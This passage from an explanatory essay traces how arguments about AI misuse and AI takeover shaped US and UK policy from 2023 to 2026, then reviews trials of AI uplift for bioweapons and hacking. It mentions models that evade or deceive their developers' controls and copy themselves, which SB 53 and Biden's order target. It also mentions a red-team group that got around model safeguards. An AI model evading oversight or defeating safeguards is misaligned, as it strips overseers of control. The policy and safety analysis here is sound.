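The weapons clause restates M3 in legal language, including the detail that the user is a novice. The clause on human control comes closest to the takeover argument, but it doesn't specify whose purpose the evasion serves. A model that hides from its developers to pursue its own goal would fit the definition, and so might one that helps a criminal hide from the police. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described all three examples as "potential national security risks" in a 2023 CNAS commentary. An official who read the control clause that way could accept it without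 a theory of machine minds.

The order based its main duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

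The order required companies to report any tests they had done on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy and spread itself. Self-copying matters mostly to the takeover argument, but the rest of the order dealt more with misuse. It required the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, without mentioning evasion of control. It also made federal research funding depend on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

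However, the order did not require companies to pass any test. A company whose model gave highly useful advice on anthrax had to report the result, but the order did not forbid the model's release.

### A license for four risks

In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework for a federal law. The text is archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Developers of the most advanced future models would have to notify an oversight body before training and obtain a license before release. Low-risk models could be fully open, while riskier ones might be limited to vetted customers.

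The license would depend only on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney said the aim was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI". Moran wanted American innovators to keep "a competitive edge over our adversaries". None of the four senators mentioned an AI with goals of its own.

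In this case, the misuse argument supported licensing, a stronger power than anything in Biden's order. A licensing requirement can stop a release and could have kept some models from becoming open, as LeCun and Ng feared. But it would take effect only when a company was about to release a model.

This timing was one of the main objections from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. MIRI (2024) called the framework "an excellent first step" and asked the senators to add risks from "model autonomy", meaning harmful behavior that no user requested. Such behavior could occur during training or internal testing, before anyone applied for a license, even if the person running the model meant no harm.

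MIRI admitted that autonomy risks are harder to test for than misuse. In a misuse test, experts choose the most dangerous acts and see whether the model, alone or with a novice, can carry them out, whereas a test of autonomy has to establish everything the model might be able to do. MIRI also pointed out that, at least at first, security measures that prevent a model from being stolen would help stop it from copying itself elsewhere, which is the kind of overlap Sunstein described.

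MIRI's remaining complaint, which would concern both camps, was that highly capable models would fall well below the framework's threshold within two years. The computing power needed for a given level of ability was halving about every eight months, so after two years, matching a model that had needed 10^26 operations would take only an eighth as many.

In December 2024, the senators turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but did not include MIRI's addition. The bill's red-teaming standards "shall only address" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, although the office would also have studied unforeseen risks every two years.

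Supporters nevertheless described the bill more broadly. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* that it would guard against "the misuse and misalignment" of powerful models. People worried about takeover could hope that an office with power over releases would later address their concerns too, but the bill's testing rules did not provide for that. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later.

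### Chaos without superintelligence

Congress had meanwhile received an official opinion on both arguments. A 2022 law required the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could devastate civilization in the next 30 years, and the department gave the work to RAND. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. (This is Anu Narayanan of RAND, not the Princeton computer scientist.)

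Willis and colleagues compared AI to gasoline on a fire. In their view, AI has no physical effect of its own but makes other dangers worse, either because malicious people use it or because it fails in ways that are hard to notice and correct. "Such chaos does not require the development of superintelligent or supercapable AI," they wrote. For example, a faulty warning system might lead a president to believe that enemy missiles were on the way. AI might also help design a pathogen, though they stressed that the path from knowledge to a working weapon is long and difficult.

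They found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises among philosophers. In support, they cited only an article about AI consciousness and a paper questioning whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. T1 to T5 do not require consciousness, since a system can plan without feeling anything, and a gradual rise in ability can reach the same level as a sudden one.

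RAND was also not persuaded that AI misuse would be catastrophic. Willis and colleagues found "simply inadequate evidence" that the extra chaos from AI would lead to a global catastrophe in the same 30 years, and little evidence for assessing the risk of a deliberately engineered pathogen. For them, the misuse argument differed from the takeover argument because it started from dangers the government already recognized.

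### California and New York

Congress passed neither proposal, and the most demanding bill to reach a governor or president came from California. Fortune (2024) described Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, as a measure against the use of AI for "nefarious purposes, such as cyberattacks or to perfect biological weapons". The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) also covers AI that commits serious crimes with limited human oversight, which Fortune's description omits. The bill would have required developers to build in the ability to shut their models down completely, a remedy aimed at T5 as much as at terrorism.

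Supporters of California's SB 1047 used arguments about both AI takeover and misuse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis with a warning from current and former AI company employees about a loss of control that could end in human extinction. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, instead listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes carried out by autonomous AI. It conceded that models did not yet have these abilities.

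The bill also adopted the idea of marginal risk. It would exclude harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. This answers part of Kapoor and colleagues' objection that information about dangerous pathogens is already online. It deals less clearly with the case Amodei worried about, in which the facts are all public but the model explains how to put them together.

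The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and faked sexual images. She considered the bill speculative even though it addressed biological weapons and cyberattacks.

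Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when a small specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Kaelber's later point about biological design tools gives the first objection some support.

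Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked with Kapoor on marginal risk, was one of the main writers of their June 2025 report. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that developers report serious incidents. This approach suits people who disagree about the danger, because disclosure produces the evidence that both sides say they lack. The experts also wrote that evidence had grown since their March draft for concerns about AI helping novices with CBRN weapons and about loss of control.

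Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon |
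| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Only as crimes a model commits by itself |
| AI acting by itself | Serious crimes with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without oversight; evading its developer's or user's control | Serious crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
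| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, incident reports | Published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours |
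| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but removed the ban on release.

Only the weapons clause of SB 53 clearly reflects the misuse uplift argument. The cyberattack clause requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes a hacker who only asks a model for advice. The law also explicitly covers evasion of control. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes loss of control among its four main risks,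 as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes.

The senators' bill covered almost only misuse and did not pass, while SB 53 includes loss of control and became law. This is evidence against the idea that AI laws pass because they leave out takeover. The important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in what developers had to do. Wiener dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on dangerous releases, and the largest developers mostly had to publish and follow their own safety plans. A company could accept those duties without believing the arguments about either misuse or takeover.

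### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That ended the duty to report training runs and test results. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule. On January 23, Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February, Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

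In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the center's new instructions still included testing AI models for national security dangers, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems.

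Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable" risks were not the risks with the most evidence. Nobody had carried out a chemical or biological mass attack with AI's help, while faked sexual images already had thousands of victims. A year earlier, Lofgren had used "demonstrable" for a list that included those images and left out weapons. Lutnick's usage makes more sense if a demonstrable risk is one that a laboratory can test for. Researchers can measure whether a model answers questions about nerve agents or finds flaws in software, and the government already employs people who know the right answers.

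The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster construction of data centers, fewer regulations and more open models, and told agencies to remove references to misinformation and diversity from the government's main guide to AI risk. It also warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new dangers in cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and it assigned CAISI to evaluate them. Its biosecurity section accepted that AI could help malicious people make pathogens, and proposed requiring federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, a stricter version of a measure in Biden's order.

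The plan left out most of the everyday harms in Harris's speech and the explicit reference to models evading human control, but it proposed a research program on understanding how AI systems work and keeping them under control. It presented unpredictable behavior as an obstacle to using AI in defense, where lives are at stake, and did not mention takeover. A person who accepted T3 and a general who only wanted reliable equipment could both support that research.

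In December 2025 Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also linked American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". The federal government therefore accepted a version of the misuse argument while trying to limit some of the state laws based on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 2026 executive order brought back some tasks from Biden's order.

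The British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans renamed theirs. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle belonged to a Labour government that had little in common with Trump's, so Republican ideology alone cannot explain the turn toward security. The name changes are little evidence of whether either institute then neglected loss of control.

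### Testing, but no veto

By the end of 2025, the misuse argument had helped change policy in several ways. Britain and the United States had government teams that tested leading models. In August 2024 the American institute, later renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It kept working with companies after the change of president. California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York was about to do so. Officials from both American parties had endorsed checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

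American and British testing depended on companies' consent. No agency in either country had clear legal authority to keep a model off the market if it failed a test for biological or cyber misuse. Congress had not created a licensing system, required developers to pass a common set of tests, or restricted the release of open models.

Amodei had asked for most of the American measures in 2023. He had also asked for a legal requirement that models pass certain tests before release, the main request that was not enacted. The officials who accepted his description of the danger had therefore not accepted this remedy. M1 to M4 do not settle how much delay or expense is justified, and politicians and companies mostly fought over that question.

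### Other reasons for choosing misuse

LeCun argued that AI companies spread fear in order to write the rules. This fits some of what happened in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate that May for an agency that would license powerful models, and two months later Amodei recommended in testimony strict security standards that a small competitor might struggle to meet. But OpenAI and Google later joined Meta in opposing a California bill with real obligations. Company lobbying is a better explanation for why the duties became lighter than for why officials cared about biological weapons.

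The government took advice from researchers as well as companies. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's report. This suggests that people worried about takeover had some influence on the order, and it may help explain the clause on evading human control. It does not show that Open Philanthropy dictated RAND's opinions, and RAND's own assessment a year later dismissed the possibility of takeover within the next 30 years.

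Existing law also made weapons an easier subject than AI takeover. The United States had banned biological weapons for decades, and a federal statute already made it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that they use it. A politician who wanted to stop AI from giving such instruction was extending a widely accepted rule. There was no comparable rule about machines taking power. Some people wanted a new law because the statute requires intent, so it may not apply to a company that releases a chatbot carelessly but does not intend an attack.

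The simplest alternative explanation is that misuse fitted the work that security agencies already did. The senators proposed to staff their oversight body with specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security, whom the government already employed. Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), went to the heads of the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, among others. Klippenstein points out that American officials had worried about chemical and biological terrorism since at least the Clinton administration, and quotes the Department of Homeland Security's view that AI was "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face". An agency with a biological weapons office could add AI to that office's work, but no office existed to deal with machines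 that seek power.

Familiarity and premise economy are hard to separate, because officials are less likely to doubt a premise that matches their daily work. Fraud and sexual images allow a rough comparison, because the misuse argument's premises are less doubtful for these crimes than for pathogens. These crimes did not dominate the rules for AI models, which suggests that the certainty of the premises was not all that mattered. The federal tests, the senators' license and the definitions of catastrophe in California and New York were all about rarer and much larger harms.

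In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Sexual images were the harm with the best evidence, and the act set federal penalties for publishing them. It places duties on the people who post the images and the websites that host them, but not on the companies that build the models.

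## 2023–2026: Testing whether AI helps attackers

When Amodei warned senators about biological weapons in July 2023, nobody had published a controlled experiment on whether language models help people make them. The misuse argument needs such experiments because it depends heavily on M2, that attackers lack some ability, and M3, that AI supplies it. It drops the premises about what machines will want (T2 to T4), which are very hard to test and could go decades without a decisive experiment. Researchers can test M2 and M3, and if someone claims that this year's chatbots turn novices into virologists, an experiment could disprove it within months.

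### Six steps to an attack

An attack with a biological weapon requires a series of successes, much as Carlsmith's takeover does. Biosecurity researchers call the series a "biorisk chain". *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides it into six steps:

- Insight. Somebody forms the intention to cause harm.
- Idea. They choose a method and make a plan.
- Sequence. They obtain the biological data, such as a pathogen's genome.
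- Biosystem. They create the physical pathogen.
- Testing. They check that it harms living things.
- Dispersal. They release it.

The paper roughly rates the chance of success as high for the first three steps, medium for dispersal, and low for creating and testing the pathogen, both of which take a lot of time, money, knowledge and equipment. A chatbot most obviously helps with planning and finding data, which are already the easy steps.

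The table below uses invented figures for one novice who already wants to carry out an attack. Each figure is the chance that the novice completes that step after completing all the steps above it.

| Step | Without AI | AI makes planning perfect | AI helps in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Idea | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Sequence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Biosystem | 1% | 1% | 10% |
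| Testing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Dispersal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Whole attack | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Perfect help with planning doubles the novice's chance of success, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The chance remains low because 99 out of 100 people who get as far as creating the pathogen still fail at that step. Partial help in the laboratory, enough to raise success at that step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, makes the attack ten times as likely. In general, help with a step that already succeeds with probability p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p. That limit is 2 for planning and 100 for creating the pathogen, so researchers who test only planning could miss most of the danger.

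A real attacker might skip testing, and a choice at one step affects the others. For example, a deadlier strain may be harder to obtain. AI could also persuade more people to try, which would raise the number of successful attacks even if no attacker's chance of success improved.

The number of steps also affects who is most dangerous. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) modeled attackers with different amounts of power and found that a powerful actor would be the most likely source of an attack, although weak actors are far more numerous. To use invented figures again, suppose an expert group completes each step 90% of the time and a novice 30%. Over six steps, the group is 729 times as likely to succeed, so it is the bigger threat even if there are 100 novices for every such group. Over two steps, it is only nine times as likely to succeed, so the novices together are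 the bigger threat. An AI system that removed steps would therefore matter more than one that made each step a little easier. In a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, Montague (2023) argued instead that a pathogen with such grave consequences would need a large research program, and that governments should concentrate on detecting such programs.

### Plans on paper

Early experiments dealt almost entirely with information and planning. In 2023 Soice and colleagues let three small groups of students without scientific training use chatbots, and concluded that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible". But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that no group worked with the internet alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added.

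In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared attack plans written with and without a language model. They formed 12 teams of three researchers, most with some experience of biology or language models, to play attackers such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Four teams used only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores.

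Plans made without a language model scored 3.52 on average, and those made with one scored 3.30. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to carry out. The trial's main weakness was its size, with only four comparison teams. Team members' abilities also seemed to matter more than access to AI. Of three extra teams in the same exercise, two had models but little experience of biology or AI, and they came last and third from last among all 15. The other extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, came first, but they got their best biological information from reading published research carefully.

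One of the two models also refused to answer many questions, and its users went back to Google. The trial therefore partly measured how well safeguards worked in 2023, and it is weak evidence about what the same model could do without them.

OpenAI tried to avoid this problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and half also used GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had five hours for five written research tasks, which covered stages from forming an idea to releasing a biological agent.

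GPT-4 raised accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. It didn't save either group any time. With about 25 people in each condition, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect. They concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and noted that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

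People drew opposite conclusions from these two results. An EA Forum user who had shared earlier claims about the danger posted *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, partly because it seemed important to share the negative result too. But Gary Marcus, despite his low opinion of language models, called OpenAI's study "deeply worrisome" in the title of a February 2024 post that Generative AI for Curious People cites. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that researchers should use them to design better ones. Walsh was right about the statistics, because a study too small to detect a moderate effect can't rule one out.

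### The case for doubt

Peppin and colleagues reviewed this evidence in December 2024. They included Kapoor and Bommasani, from the earlier work on marginal risk, and employees of Cohere and Mistral, AI companies with a commercial interest in the answer. They found that two studies had compared a chatbot with the internet alone and reported their statistics in full, and that neither had shown a significant effect. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from an earlier model, Claude 3, but without enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

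They also argued that the studies had tested the wrong stage of an attack. Getting information is an early step, and no harm is possible until somebody makes a pathogen and releases it, which takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory. They cited some estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. To their knowledge, nobody had studied how better access to information affects the later steps.

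Peppin and colleagues were almost as doubtful about specialized software for designing proteins and genomes. These tools predict patterns without modeling much physics or chemistry, the data needed to train them is expensive and scattered, and using them well takes expertise. They thought any danger would come mainly from states and other sophisticated users. Kaelber's later figures on protein design suggest that this software improved quickly, but the threat he describes also requires a trained team.

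The paper's conclusion quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. People disagree about whether M3 is extraordinary. A good tutor would be expected to give at least some help to someone learning a difficult craft, but the claim that this help is enough to produce a catastrophe is surprising. Peppin and colleagues accepted that AI might add to the danger in future and called it "irresponsible" to dismiss this possibility. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain, pay more attention to specialized models, and use proper comparison groups.

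Other critics doubted M1 and M2. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that biological weapons are rare because they are hard to make and are bad weapons, and that AI might not change this much soon. Their view fits RAND's history of terrorism, in which Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The typical biological attack killed nobody. However, we would also expect people without AI to have failed if M2 were true.

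Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk* objected to the policy conclusion, calling AI "precisely the wrong layer of the production chain to target". A person could accept M3 and still agree with this objection if checking DNA orders stops an attack more cheaply than restricting models does.

### Models overtake the experts

By 2025 the language models were much better at biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organization, had created the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virology laboratories. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) calls it much more informative than other public biology tests, because it draws on practical knowledge that people can't simply look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and the best model at the time outperformed 94%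 of them.

The experts scored low partly because the marking is strict. In the usual version of the test, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false one. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, independently, would get only 22% of the questions fully right. The low score therefore does not show that virologists are ignorant of their field. The comparison with models is still fair if both face the same marking, and on that basis the best models scored higher than the experts.

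A model that knows more than a virologist is still several steps away from helping someone make a weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test also measures knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Companies don't all give their models the same version, and Beam's developers left out the 172 of 279 questions that require images.

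Anthropic tested people using its models as well as the models alone. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had only 8 to 10 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the internet group. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the model performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and earlier models.

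This was close to RAND's design but produced the opposite result. Anthropic said this was because models had improved substantially since 2023. That is probably part of the reason, but RAND's teams also had models with safeguards, and one of those models often refused to help. The two trials differed in too many ways to tell how much of the change came from better models.

The main weakness of Anthropic's trial was that the company did not publish its marking scheme, so outsiders had to trust it about a test of its own product. Ho and Berg found one of Anthropic's thresholds baffling. The company had said that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk, but the internet group's baseline was 25%, so nobody could improve on it more than fourfold if the highest possible score was 100%.

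Other results for the same models were less alarming. Anthropic had biosecurity staff at Deloitte write 33 questions about biological weapons and decided it would be concerned if a model beat experts on 27 of them. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than the previous model. No Claude model could complete a test that involved designing DNA that would work and also get past the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 4 stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, which include filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

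Ho and Berg thought this decision was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. These opinions are compatible because Anthropic was asking whether it could rule the danger out, while Peppin and colleagues had asked whether anyone had demonstrated it. Much of the dispute about biology comes from this disagreement over the burden of proof, and a trial with an ambiguous result doesn't change either side's position.

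### Novices in a laboratory

Both sides agreed that somebody should test people doing physical work. Anthropic had run a small trial in 2024 in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures with or without Claude. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so the skills that papers leave out may be less of an obstacle than many people had assumed. The trial was too small and its tasks were too easy to settle much.

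*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together resemble making a common laboratory virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the work, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

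The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved this, so AI made no detectable difference. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant.

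Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got before failing, and a larger share of the AI group reached each stage in 21 of 22 cases. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

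The trial's biggest weakness was that almost everybody failed. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead on the main measure. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also provided the laboratory and materials and set the tasks as separate exercises. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, but might also have more than eight weeks and a stronger motive.

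The result still surprised forecasters, who had greatly overestimated both groups. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Those forecasts implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, just below the upper limit of 2.35 in Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core tasks. The trial therefore made a large effect look less likely but did not quite rule out the predicted one.

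### Good answers, failed experiments

The same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much bigger effect. Its 57 novices worked entirely on computers. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered difficult biology questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several language models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer design or coding task, with or without the models, and had up to 13 hours for the hardest.

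The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. With AI, they also outscored experts who had used only the internet on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two groups. Those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't measure knowledge alone. The main weakness is that most of the tests depended on the same ten people. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped using one of the tests early.

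AI multiplied participants' accuracy by about four in the computer-based study and their success by perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory study. Participants in both studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the people rather than from newer technology.

One reason is that experts write the questions in a biology test, so the model receives a precise description of the problem in the right technical vocabulary. A novice in a laboratory may not know that there is a problem, or which details matter, and can't easily tell a good answer from a wrong one that sounds confident. In Hong and colleagues' study, the models frequently gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals for one task. The AI group submitted its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but was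 no more likely to order the right ones.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a study that involved no laboratory work. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so people were losing some of the benefit by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. This could change as people get used to AI or as models need less guidance. In the laboratory trial, though, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells.

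Physical skill is another reason, because it is hard to teach someone in words what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

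Laboratory work also requires success at many stages in a row. A model can improve the instructions for every stage and still leave most people stuck at the hardest one. This is why Hong and colleagues could find the AI group ahead at nearly every stage but no difference between the groups at the end.

### People who are already halfway there

Most of these experiments studied novices, partly because people making the misuse argument had warned governments about novices. Biden's order referred to "non-experts", and Anthropic's threshold concerned people with basic scientific training. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, think this emphasis is a mistake. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni quotes their complaint that AI companies are "overly focused" on a lone terrorist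 with a virus, which leaves terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined".

Someone with a biology degree and a few years of laboratory work can already grow cells and recognize a wrong answer. They might be stuck on one or two specialized problems, where an expert assistant is most useful. If only about 30,000 people can now do the whole job, AI could enlarge that group considerably by helping the people just below it, even if it did nothing for undergraduates. A null result from a trial of novices would not rule this out. Sandberg and Nelson's model also suggests that, while an attack still requires many steps, the people to worry about are those who are already fairly capable.

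The evidence on this group is limited and mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but only the biologists had the version that answered every question. According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI later said that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. After a specialist spent two days asking Claude Opus 4 about designing weapons, however, Anthropic reported that the model had given some help but was unlikely to assist experts to a seriously worrying degree. No published trial comparable to the laboratory one has randomly assigned people with intermediate skills to use AI.

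This objection makes the laboratory trial less reassuring, but it also changes the misuse argument. The original fear was that AI would enable the angriest person in a million to commit mass killing. Limiting the argument to trained biologists leaves far fewer people, so M1 becomes harder to satisfy. There may still be enough of them to worry about, but Bostrom's argument from large numbers no longer shows that.

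### Hacking is easier to test

The evidence on hacking became much clearer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack step by step. AISI gives each model a foothold inside the network, and the model then has to find weaknesses, move from one machine to the next and recover from its own mistakes without help.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones". AISI reported that a later version of the model completed it in six out of ten attempts and solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three out of ten. No model had solved "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three out of ten attempts.

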